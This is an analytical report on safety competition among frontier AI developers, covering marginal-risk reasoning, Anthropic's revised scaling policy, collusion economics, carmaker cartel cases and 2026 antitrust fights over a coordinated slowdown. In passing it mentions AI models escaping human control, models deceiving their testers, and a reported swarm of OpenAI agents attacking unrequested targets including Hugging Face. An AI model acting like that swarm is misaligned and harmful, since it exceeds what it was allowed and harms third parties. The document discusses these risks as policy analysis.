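Even a perfectly informed company could increase the total risk by copying a careless rival. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that would have to hold for the total risk from misuse to stay the same. Criminals would have to know about the rival's less protected model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They doubt that the first two always hold and think the third unlikely, citing research by Jones and colleagues (2024) on how people can combine models for harmful purposes.

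Suppose 1,000 people want help with a weapon. Of these, 700 seek out the model with the weakest safeguards, a rival's, which helps 10 per cent of them. The other 300 use a better-known model that they already have, which helps 1 per cent, so 73 people get help in total. If the maker of the better-known model lowers its safeguards to the rival's level, the number rises to 100, an increase of more than a third. The company's reasoning would have been correct only for the 700 who were using the rival's model anyway.

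The harm from accidents depends more directly on the number of users. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, or encourages a suicidal person to act, harms the people who talk to it. A competitor's equally bad chatbot doesn't make those conversations any safer, so the harm grows with each company that relaxes its standards.

The companies' argument is weakest for loss of control. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control. A second such model roughly doubles the chance of an escape, and if six companies each released one, the chance of at least one escape would be nearly 6 per cent, assuming independence. Several escaped models might also interact, for example by exchanging code and strategies. Nobody chooses which model escapes the way a criminal chooses which model to use, so a rival's model does not excuse releasing another.

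Courts have faced this reasoning before. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at their mine, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable. An AI company that recognised a danger, installed a safeguard and then removed it because a competitor had none would also struggle to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

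### One defector and many small steps

If each company compares itself with the least careful one, a single defector can set the standard for everybody. Suppose that all the imaginary developers A to E, with safety scores from 0.9 down to 0.5, except E have adopted OpenAI's rule that they must remain more protective than the rival they are responding to. If E's score falls to 0.3, the other four may all drop to just above 0.3 while still following the rule. The group's average could then fall from 0.7 to about 0.3 because one member changed its behaviour. In practice some would stay higher because of their customers, staff or convictions.

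A rule that keeps each company ahead of its rival also fails if companies misjudge each other. Suppose two companies' safeguards both score 0.80, but each company underestimates the other's score by 0.05, considers that gap large enough to act on, and sets its own level 0.01 above its estimate. The first moves to 0.76, which the second estimates as 0.71, so the second moves to 0.72. After ten such moves the level is 0.40, and each company has sincerely believed throughout that it was the more careful of the two. Requiring public evidence for each adjustment, as OpenAI does, would probably stop the decline earlier, provided that rivals responded with evidence of their own.

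Williams and colleagues also describe a slower decline that can happen without a defector, which they compare to a frog in gradually heated water. Each company lowers a safeguard only when the increase in risk seems small, and nobody keeps track of the total. If six companies each made four changes, and each change raised total risk by 2 per cent, total risk would end up 61 per cent higher. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, has warned of the same "risk creep".

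Other industries rarely reason this way. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The nearest parallel they found is in biological research, where one more laboratory studying a virus that many others already hold may add little risk, but those laboratories are strictly regulated. They recommend much more analysis and public discussion before the practice becomes accepted.

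### The argument over version 3.0

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post written in a personal capacity from inside Anthropic, defended the company's rewritten policy on the day it came out. According to the post, Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said explicitly that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Outsiders had come to see the old version as binding on the company, but it never quite was. On this view, the new text is weaker than many people believed the old one to be, but not much weaker than the old one actually was.

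That defence is fair as far as the wording goes, but it overlooks the change in the default. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to hold back unless it invoked an exception and publicly took responsibility. Now it can go ahead unless the evidence triggers one of its promises to delay, and Anthropic says it will often lack the information to tell whether that has happened.

Williams and Freund, also at GovAI, were cautiously favourable. They think it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain commitments it won't follow. They also value the new risk reports and the public list of safety goals that came with the rewrite, although both documents still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. Their main worry was that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding comparable transparency.

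*The Voluntary Brake*, an essay on Substack, accepts that a cautious company can leave the frontier while others remain there. It takes this as proof that voluntary promises can't be the final authority on safety, because the market rewards speed even when restraint would be better for the public. Anthropic would agree with much of that, and writes in the policy that the best way to apply its recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers.

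The rewrite is in some tension with Anthropic's belief in leading by example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. If this works as well as he believes, an unconditional promise should influence other companies in a similar way, and making it conditional weakens that influence. But a promise that would make the company lose its place at the frontier might attract no imitators, and Amodei thinks the leading company has the most influence.

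Amodei also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this is not worth it, because Anthropic draws its competitors into a race towards superintelligence as well as better practice. He regards even the best current practice as "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a competitor that matched Anthropic in every respect would still be unsafe.

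### Matching the best and following the worst

The two kinds of clause are easy to confuse because both use the word "competitor". A company that promises to match the best has to improve when a rival does, while a company with permission to follow the worst is allowed to get worse when a rival does. The table shows each rule, in its simplest form, applied to developer B, which starts at 0.8.

| What the rivals do | B may follow the worst | B must match the best |
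|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes: A is at 0.9 and E at 0.5 | B may fall to just above 0.5 | B must rise to 0.9 |
| E falls to 0.3 | B may fall to just above 0.3 | B must still rise to 0.9 |
| A, C, D and E all fall to 0.3 | B may fall to just above 0.3 | B may fall to 0.3 |

A promise to match the best rival protects the public from one careless developer, or even three, as long as another still has strong safeguards. Once every rival is unsafe, the promise protects nobody, and B could drop most of its safeguards without breaking it. The promise as written is then slightly weaker than OpenAI's clause, which would require B to stay a little ahead of its rivals and announce the change.

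Anthropic's promise to match its competitors is weaker than the rule in the right-hand column. In the table's first row, if E had a highly capable model and could not make a strong case for its safety, Anthropic in B's place would not have to reach 0.9. It would only have to make a significant effort to adopt whichever of A's safeguards cost about the same. Anthropic's promise for when it is ahead works better because it still holds if all the rivals are unsafe, as long as they are also far behind, which is when caution hurts the company least.

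Anthropic also expects that it would slow or temporarily pause development if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to an article in Lawfare. Like the promise to match safe competitors, this could raise safety across the whole group, but it depends on a way to verify what the others are doing, and one developer could defeat it by refusing.

When every rival is unsafe and close behind, the public has to rely on what a company promised to do regardless of its rivals. Anthropic's promises include keeping its protections against AI help with chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now, and publishing a risk report every three to six months. For models that can automate AI research, it promises specific work on security, monitoring and testing, but says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

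## Why a small group can keep the benchmark low

A promise to match the best rival protects the public only while at least one rival is careful. Safety work takes money and time, so developers judged against each other have a reason to do less of it together. A developer that cuts back alone falls behind the others on safety, but if they all cut back, the benchmark falls too and nobody faces a penalty. Economists call it collusion when the compared firms coordinate to keep the benchmark easy. The firms may make an explicit agreement, or they may collude tacitly, with each holding back because it expects the others to do the same only as long as it does.

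### A game with a prize

The following example is a game with invented numbers. Each year a regulator gives a prize worth 30 to the safest developer in a group, and developers that tie for first share it. Each developer either makes an effort on safety, which costs 4, or makes none. The regulator measures the results perfectly.

If none of the three developers makes an effort, they split the prize of 30 and get 10 each. If all three do, they still split the prize, but each has spent 4 and keeps only 6. As a group, they are therefore better off if nobody makes an effort. But if only one does, it wins the whole prize and keeps 26. If the contest took place only once, all three would make the effort and end up with 6 each.

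When the contest takes place every year, the others can respond. Suppose nobody makes an effort until one developer does, and from then on all of them compete every year. The first developer to make an effort gets 26 instead of 10 in the first year, a gain of 16, and 6 instead of 10 in every later year, a loss of 4. Whether that is worthwhile depends on its discount factor, the value it puts today on a unit of money it will receive next year. At a discount factor of 0.8, the later losses are together worth 4 × 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 16, the same as the first year's gain. A developer with a higher discount factor does better by making no effort.

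In general, with n developers, a prize P and a cost of effort k, a group can keep effort at zero if its members' discount factor is at least

1 − k / [P(1 − 1/n)]

| Developers | Each gets if none makes an effort | Each gets if all do | First-year payoff from breaking ranks | Lowest discount factor that sustains collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 11 | 26 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 26 | 0.80 |
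| 6 | 5 | 1 | 26 | 0.84 |

Smaller groups collude more easily in this game. A developer that stops colluding gains more in a larger group, because it takes a prize it would otherwise have shared with more developers, but it loses 4 a year in the later competition whatever the group's size. A developer that discounts the future at 20 per cent a year has a discount factor of 0.83, so it could collude in a group of two or three but not quite in a group of six. If the contest also had a 10 per cent chance of ending each year, the effective discount factor would be 0.75, and only a pair could collude.

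A larger prize makes collusion harder. With a prize of 60, three developers could sustain collusion only with a discount factor of at least 0.90. With a prize below 6, they would make no effort even without colluding, because each already gets a third of the prize when nobody tries, and the other two-thirds would be worth less than the 4 that the effort costs.

The game leaves out developers' reasons for safety work other than the prize, such as their customers, their staff and their own fear of an accident. Collusion would so remove only the extra effort that the comparison was meant to produce. Patience also makes collusion possible but not certain. Patient developers that expect each other to compete will do so every year, and economic theory gives little help in predicting whether a particular group will collude or compete.

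### Fining the liar or rewarding the truth

Shleifer recognised that firms could undermine his scheme by colluding. Later economists worked out when firms could do this and how a regulator could respond, mostly using models in which firms report their costs.

If firms act independently, a regulator can get honest reports almost for free. Tangerås describes a scheme that pays a bonus to any firm that appears more productive than the rest of its industry. No firm wants to fall behind the others, so all the productive firms perform well and none collects the bonus.

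Tangerås (2002), in *Collusion-proof yardstick competition*, studied firms that can sign a secret agreement before they learn their own costs but can't communicate afterwards. Collusion harms the public in this model only if the firms can commit to paying each other. If they can, the regulator has to accept more inefficiency from the less productive firms than it otherwise would, and the benefit of comparing firms vanishes as their circumstances become nearly identical. This reverses the usual advice, because when firms act independently, comparing them is most informative if they are similar. Intuitively, if two firms have the same costs and coordinate their reports, the regulator learns nothing new from the second report.

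The result depends on when the firms make their agreement. *Collusion-Proof Yardstick Competition* (Tangerås, 1999, working paper) contrasts it with Laffont and Martimort's finding that the cost of collusion disappears when firms are nearly identical. In Laffont and Martimort's model, the firms may already have secrets from each other when they agree, and the regulator can exploit that.

AI developers could hardly pay each other openly to neglect safety, but they could compensate each other in other ways, such as by supplying cheap computing power. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, points out that firms can compensate each other in kind or through concessions in another market.

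Collusion can also hold without any contract. Chong and Huet (2006), in *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives*, model two identical local monopolies that deal with a regulator indefinitely. In each period, conditions are either good or bad for both firms, and only the firms know which. When conditions are good, both firms gain if both report bad conditions, because the regulator then demands less of them. If their reports differ, the regulator can infer that the firm reporting bad conditions lied.

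The regulator can then fine the liar or reward the firm that told the truth. If the firms met only once, a fine could be enough to keep both honest. But when they meet repeatedly, no fine can break up their collusion, because a firm that tells the truth saves nothing by exposing the other and loses the profit from future lies.

A reward tempts a firm to be the first to expose a shared lie. If each firm gains 1 from the lie whenever conditions are good, and the regulator pays 5 to a firm that exposes it, the firms need a discount factor of at least 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 to keep colluding. A reward of 10 raises the minimum to 0.9. The formula has the same form as the one for the prize game.

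But if the regulator makes the reward too large, a firm in bad conditions will claim good ones to collect it. If the burden of effort rises with the square of the effort, the largest reward that avoids false claims is at most three times what a firm gains from a shared lie, so firms with a discount factor above two-thirds can still collude. Chong and Huet add that a regulator may be unable to promise a very large reward credibly, for political or economic reasons.

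They therefore consider auctioning the two monopolies every few years and comparing the firms in between. A firm that bids honestly while the other sticks to the agreement wins both markets. If the comparison lasts only one or two periods after each auction, the firms can always share the markets. If it lasts five, their condition implies that the agreement breaks down for discount factors between about 0.52 and 0.83. Firms that are more or less patient than that can still sustain it.

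### Students as regulated monopolists

*Collusion under Yardstick Competition* (Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues, 2004) reports a laboratory test of yardsticks with 29 pairs of students at Tilburg University. Each student ran a local monopoly for 50 rounds and chose its unit cost. A higher cost, up to 20, gave the student a larger "management benefit", representing an easier life, but the best cost for society was 4. In 16 pairs the regulator capped each firm's price at the other firm's cost, as Shleifer proposed. In the other 13 it capped the price at the average of both firms' costs.

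Students who acted independently should have reached the social optimum under Shleifer's rule and a cost of about 13 under the average, but Shleifer's rule did worse.

| Result | Price capped at the rival's cost | Price capped at the average of both |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs colluding perfectly in over half the rounds | 56% | under 20% |
| Average number of perfectly collusive rounds, out of 50 | 27.3 | 11.3 |
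| Predicted welfare without collusion, as a share of the maximum | 100% | 91% |
| Actual welfare | 76% | 88% |

Shleifer's rule produced little more welfare than the 73 per cent that full collusion would have given. Potters and colleagues attribute this to how little competing firms earn under the rule. They would have earned 144 each per round under Shleifer's rule and 353 under the average, compared with 400 for colluding firms under either. Firms were more tempted to stop colluding under Shleifer's rule, but the competition that followed would have reduced their earnings much more.

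The students reached these outcomes without an agreement, by responding to each other. The student with the lower cost in one round raised it in the next more than half the time. Potters and colleagues suggest that Shleifer's rule also made signals clearer. A firm that raised its cost under that rule could only be helping the other, whereas under the average it also raised its own permitted price. Similarly, if a safety benchmark left out a developer's own score, a developer that did less safety work would make its rivals look better without making its own benchmark any easier, and they could read that as an invitation to do less too.

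In *Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices*, Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder (2015) tested four yardsticks with 132 students in Groningen. One firm in each pair was twice the size of the other, and the students could chat anonymously before each round. Each game lasted at least 20 rounds, then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The best price for consumers was 1, and the price under full collusion was 12.

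| What sets a firm's price | Predicted price without collusion | Lowest discount factor for collusion | Average price in the experiment | Rounds with full collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size-weighted average of both firms | 6.67 | 1.00 | 10.76 | 43% |
| Simple average of both firms | 6.00 | 0.50 | 10.99 | 71% |
| The other firm's cost | 1.00 | 0.50 | 9.80 | 56% |
| The lowest cost in the group | 12.00 | 0 | 11.65 | 92% |

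The best-performer rule, the closest to a top-runner standard, had the worst result. A firm that cut its cost below the other's would lower its own price by the same amount, so it had nothing to gain from leading. If all the others stay at a comfortable level, a purely self-interested firm stays there too, without being threatened. The 92 per cent therefore probably reflects firms doing what the rule encouraged, with little need for coordination. Japanese manufacturers had more reason to lead because efficient products sold better, yet even they appear to have held back their best televisions. A safety standard based on the best developer's performance would need a separate reward for that developer.

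Prices under all four rules were much closer to 12 than to 1. The students could talk freely and nobody could prosecute them, which made collusion easier than it would be for real companies. But they started as strangers and played for about 16 euros each, while companies have years to learn each other's habits and much more money at stake.

Leaving out a firm's own cost gave the lowest average price in Groningen, although it had done worse in Tilburg. In a larger comparison with 423 students, which included some of the same sessions, Dijkstra and colleagues varied the number and size of the firms. The average price was 9.71 when the regulator left out the firm's own cost and 10.32 when it used the size-weighted average of all firms, but the difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level. With two equal firms, as in Tilburg, leaving out the firm's own cost did slightly but not significantly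 worse. There are more than two frontier developers and they are unequal, so the Groningen results are probably the better guide.

### Does a small group collude more easily?

The number of firms has a clear effect in the prize game, but in yardstick competition the effect depends on how the average is calculated. Under Shleifer's rule, a firm's price depends on the average cost of the other firms. A firm that stops colluding then gains the same amount whether it has one rival or twenty, and loses the same amount from the competition that follows. Potters and colleagues calculated that the number of firms therefore makes no difference to how patient they must be to collude. If the average includes the firm's own cost, larger groups can collude with less patience, because each firm has less influence on the average and would face tougher competition if collusion ended.

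*Industry structure and collusion with uniform yardstick competition* (Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder, 2017) found that having more firms of equal size may make collusion easier when all firms face the same average cost as their benchmark, and that this effect was stronger in the laboratory than in theory. In the 2015 experiment, three equal firms with this kind of benchmark colluded fully in 72 per cent of rounds, compared with 56 per cent for two firms. When the regulator left each firm's own cost out of its benchmark, three firms colluded fully in 63 per cent of rounds and two firms in 74 per cent.

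*Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reports experiments on ordinary markets that separated the number of firms from their incentive to collude. When that incentive stayed the same, the number of firms had no direct effect on average output or profit. Small groups may therefore collude more often because each member has more to gain from it, and a regulator can change that gain by designing the reward differently.

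Inequality between firms had a clearer effect. In the 2015 experiment, equal firms colluded fully in about two-thirds of rounds under both yardsticks, and unequal firms did so in fewer than half.

### The conditions in frontier AI

The usual conditions for tacit collusion were worked out for firms that set prices, so they apply to AI safety by analogy. Ivaldi and colleagues start from a base case in which two identical firms sell the same product and can keep the price high if their discount factor is at least 0.5. They then show how each feature of a market raises or lowers that threshold.

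Frontier AI has few developers, and each can see much of what the others do, because companies publish safety frameworks and test results and outside groups grade each company by name. Ivaldi and colleagues stress that information about individual firms helps collusion more than industry totals do, because it shows which firm deviated. A regulator that published every developer's score would give the group that information. But noisy scores would make collusion harder. In a version of their model where a firm can't tell a rival's price cut from bad luck, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67 if bad luck occurs a quarter of the time, and collusion becomes impossible if it occurs more than half the time.

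Developers also release models often, so each has many chances to respond to the others. A tacit understanding to do little on safety depends on how soon rivals' responses hurt a firm that does more. If a response takes four quarters instead of one, the threshold in the price model rises from 0.5 to 0.84 per quarter. Rivals could match a better-written safety framework within weeks, but a solution to models that deceive their testers might take them years to copy. The understanding is therefore easier to sustain over paperwork and routine safeguards than over hard research.

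Rapid change makes collusion harder to sustain. Suppose that in each period one of two firms might make a breakthrough and drive the other out. If the chance of that is 30 per cent, the threshold rises to 0.71, and at 50 per cent or more the firms can't collude at all. Developers that expect a decisive lead in capability within a year or two have little reason to keep colluding on safety scores. They also have less reason to invest in safety work whose benefits come later, so the end of collusion wouldn't necessarily bring more effort.

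Frontier developers are also unequal, as their scores on the AI Safety Index show. A firm that can meet a high standard more cheaply than its rivals has more to gain from abandoning collusion and less to fear from the competition that follows. Anthropic has pressed for legal standards that it already meets, which is the opposite of what a member of a collusive group would do.

New firms usually break up collusion over prices because they can undercut the group and take its customers. A group colluding on safety would come under pressure only from a safer outsider. Foreign developers and companies that release open-weight models are outside rivals, but most of them score lower on safety than the leading American companies, so comparison with them doesn't expose a lack of effort inside the group. Companies in the group may even use these rivals as an excuse, by arguing that their own models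 add little marginal risk when less safe ones are already available.

Davies, Olczak and Coles (2007), in *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, studied the mergers that the European Commission had opposed or questioned for fear of tacit collusion. The Commission saw tacit collusion as rare and largely confined to markets with two firms of similar size, though this is evidence of what officials believed, not of how often firms collude. Davies and Olczak (2008), in *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, found that prosecuted cartels, whose members could talk to each other, had about six members on average, often of unequal size. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) warn that the features said to make collusion easier do not reliably predict where it occurs.

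Frontier developers can also talk to each other. They belong to the same industry association, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models. *Spillovers from legal cooperation to non-competitive prices* (Hinloopen, Martin and colleagues, 2024) reports laboratory experiments in which legal cooperation in one market could lead to higher prices in another, most often when competition was moderate. Cooperation on safety research is valuable in itself, but developers might also learn from it how much effort to expect from each other.

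These conditions make a lasting agreement to neglect safety look unlikely among today's frontier developers. Their low effort has a simpler explanation, which is that no regulator offers a large reward for being safer than the rest. Developers are like the players in the game with a prize below 6, who do nothing extra even without colluding. The risk of collusion would grow if a regulator attached large payments or penalties to the comparison and the field narrowed to two or three companies of similar strength.

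### Making collusion harder

Comparing a group with an outside developer can make collusion unprofitable. Suppose that in the prize game the regulator pays only if the winner does at least as well as a developer outside the group. If that outsider makes an effort in 40 per cent of years, three colluding developers can expect 6 each, no more than they would get by competing. To have the same effect, the outsider would need to make an effort in only 27 per cent of years against a pair, but in 80 per cent against a group of six. AILuminate already uses small reference models in a similar way. It is difficult to find an outsider whose models are capable enough for a fair comparison.

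Rewards for disclosure could lead a developer to break with the group. A regulator might offer money or faster approval to a developer that shows a safeguard works after its rivals called it impractical. By the logic of Chong and Huet's model, this would work better than fining the rivals, but it could be expensive. With three developers, a prize of 30 and a discount factor of 0.9, a developer that broke with the group would gain 16 at once and lose 36 in later years, so the reward would have to exceed 20.

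The developer that comes forward also needs protection from the legal consequences. *The Effects of Private Damage Claims on Cartel Activity* (Bodnar, Fremerey and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which letting victims sue discouraged firms from forming cartels but made the remaining cartels more stable, because a firm that confessed could escape the official fine and still face lawsuits. Protecting confessing firms from those lawsuits removed the added stability. An AI developer that admitted it had held back a known safeguard could face similar claims from people its models had harmed.

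Secret or varied tests make it harder for developers to agree on how little to do. Ivaldi and colleagues describe how firms that sell differentiated products and have tacitly agreed not to upset each other can be unsure whether a Christmas promotion breaks the understanding. Developers that don't know which dangerous abilities a regulator will test next year would have similar trouble. They could still settle on low overall spending on safety, which rivals may find easier to see than any single test result.

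A regulator could also tell each developer only its own score, so that nobody could tell which developer had stopped cooperating to keep the benchmark low. But then customers, researchers looking for jobs and journalists couldn't respond to the scores either, and much of the case for a race to the top depends on their responses. The American nuclear industry instead shares its grades among chief executives and hides them from the public. That would make collusion easy if utilities didn't have such strong reasons to want the worst-run plants to improve.

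Holding contests less often, with a larger prize each time, gives each firm more reason to break from the group and delays the others' response. Ivaldi and colleagues cite the American government, which buys vaccines in bulk for this reason. An AI regulator could award one large benefit every two years instead of a small one every quarter, but between awards it would have little influence over models that developers replace within months.

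A benchmark that can't fall removes the reward for declining together. If the five imaginary developers, whose scores average 0.7, all dropped to 0.5, the regulator would keep the standard at 0.7 and penalise every one of them. But a group that stayed at 0.7 would never be penalised. The rule may even encourage stagnation, because any improvement would raise the standard permanently, giving the group more reason to avoid one, as the television makers did before officials set their targets. And if a new generation of models were harder to control, every developer might miss the old standard however hard it tried. The regulator would then have to decide whether to keep those models off the market, and comparing the developers with each other would not help it decide.

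## Where cooperation on safety becomes a cartel

Carmakers have faced three competition cases over agreements not to outdo one another on something that mattered more to the public than to car buyers. In each case the companies also had good reasons to meet, as AI developers do when they work together on safety.

### Smog, diesel exhaust and scrap cars

By the early 1950s, scientists had linked car exhaust to the smog over Los Angeles. In response, American carmakers started a joint research programme through their trade association in 1953, and in 1955 they agreed to share patents on pollution controls royalty-free. A company that invented a better device would have had to let its rivals use it for free, so it had little to gain from inventing one.

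In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It alleged that they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls and to fit new devices only on a date they had all accepted. For cars sold outside California, for example, they allegedly agreed in 1961 to wait until the 1963 models to fit a simple device that recycled engine fumes, although some companies were willing to fit it a year earlier.

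California planned to require exhaust controls on new cars once it had approved two working devices. Early in 1964 the carmakers told the state that they couldn't equip their cars before the 1967 models. The Justice Department said they had agreed on this answer among themselves. In June the state approved four devices, all from outside suppliers, and the carmakers then equipped their 1966 models. Because the requirement depended on which devices had been shown to work, the carmakers could delay it only until firms that didn't sell cars developed them.

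Los Angeles County officials, who had been writing to the carmakers about smog since 1953, asked the Justice Department to investigate in 1965. A federal grand jury heard evidence, but the department filed a civil suit instead of criminal charges. Under the consent decree of October 1969, the companies admitted nothing and paid no fine. They had to end the alleged restraints, license their existing patents to anyone without royalties, and stop making joint submissions to regulators about emission standards without permission. The allegations were never tried. California farmers whose crops smog had damaged also sued, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1973 that they lacked standing because they took no part in the market the alleged agreement restrained. People harmed by an AI model they had never used might face the same obstacle.

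The European Commission's decision of July 2021 concerned diesel cars, which emit nitrogen oxides. A car can convert most of these into nitrogen and water by injecting a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust. Using more of it cleans the exhaust better but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014, engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met regularly and agreed on tank sizes, the distance between refills and an average rate of consumption. The Commission concluded that each company therefore knew its rivals would not try to clean exhaust much better than the law required.

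The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler would have owed €727 million but paid nothing because it had reported the agreement. The Commission cut the fines by 20 per cent because it had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development. It also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were lawful, including a standard filler neck for the tank, quality standards for the fluid and joint work on dosing software.

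In April 2025 the Commission fined 15 carmakers and their European trade association about €458 million over the recycling of old cars. From 2002 to 2017, the companies agreed not to pay dismantlers for processing scrapped cars. They also agreed not to advertise how much of a scrapped car could be recycled or how much recycled material went into new ones. According to the Commission, they wanted to stop buyers from taking recycling into account, which reduced the pressure to do more than the law required. Mercedes-Benz, formerly Daimler, reported this cartel too and again escaped a fine. AI developers could weaken a safety ranking the same way, by agreeing not to publicise comparisons with each other.

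Both European cases fit the previous section's argument that a reward for disclosure can break up a group when a fine alone might not. But the Commission reached its decisions seven and eight years after the conduct ended. A similarly late decision against AI developers would probably concern models that nobody still used. Competition law might deter such an agreement, but regulators could hardly catch one in time to prevent the harm.

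### The request for a waiver

The carmakers held back a public benefit, whereas in 2026 AI developers asked for permission to improve their models' capabilities more slowly for the public's benefit, so that safety work could keep up.

More than 1,100 people, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. The signatories argued that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. In September, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His first reason is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. His second is an incident in which a swarm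 of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei thinks a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, governments would seek to coordinate with authoritarian states. Amodei wrote that some of the second step would be legally difficult. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his essay asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

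Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed federal safety requirements but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. The companies' request seems to have gone beyond conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes how they approached Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

Officials reacted badly. On 15 September Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption while lobbying for regulation. According to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026), Ferguson thought the regulations would keep new competitors out while the exemption freed the established companies from competing with each other. He said this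 was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation as part of a "conspiracy". Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies.

Critics outside the administration shared some of these doubts. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom but notes that Anthropic was winning when it proposed slowing the race. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the exemption request "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks instead.

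Ferguson's suspicion and Amodei's worry can both be justified. A slowdown could reduce the risk of catastrophe and also protect the companies now in front by prolonging their lead. The carmakers' joint research programme probably produced some useful research too, so an agreement that brings benefits may still do harm. A waiver for conversations would carry much less of this danger than a broad exemption, because each company would remain free to build what it liked. It would also achieve less, since talking doesn't bind anyone to slow down.

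### The September lawsuit

In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed on 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI) and Google. They seek to represent paying subscribers across the United States. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and that subscribers get less for their money as a result.

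The plaintiffs say the agreement largely took shape on 12 September, when Amodei published the essay and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly responded in favour. They trace its beginnings to July, when senior employees of several developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They object to rivals replacing individual responsibility with a private agreement, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption.

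The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They rely on executives' public statements and press reports, and they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. They use the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they might be breaking the law, and Altman's remark about not waiting for one as evidence of intent. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed soon afterwards that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

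The public replies seem to be weak evidence of a commitment to slow down. Amodei described coordination as still needing government support, and Altman endorsed consistent safety requirements without promising a slower schedule. Lehane's statement may help the plaintiffs more, depending on what the companies discussed in those weeks. If a court treated the waiver request as evidence of guilt, other companies would have a reason to stop asking officials what they may lawfully do.

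### Where the legal line runs

The plaintiffs rely on section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification, because such agreements are nearly always harmful. Joint research, shared testing and technical standards normally fall under the rule of reason, but a promise by competitors not to develop or release products until a certain date looks much more like an agreement to limit output.

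The legal risk of a pause depends on how the companies design it. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which testers check models for dangerous abilities, and if one developer's model fails, all developers pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the risk is small because there is no agreement. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which decides when they must pause, the risk is greater because one company's failed test still stops another company's product. A formal agreement to pause together is riskiest. Notification, verification and penalties for violations would make such a pause effective, but would also prove to a court that an agreement existed.

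Good motives may not protect the companies even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more receptive to a safety argument about AI, since a catastrophe would fall mostly on people who never bought the product.

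A company's lawyers would also worry about the cost of losing. If 50 million subscribers paid $240 a year and a jury decided that a slowdown had cost them 5 per cent of that, the damages would be $600 million a year. Antitrust law triples them to $1.8 billion, and any one defendant may have to pay the whole amount. Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny could deter even clearly beneficial cooperation.

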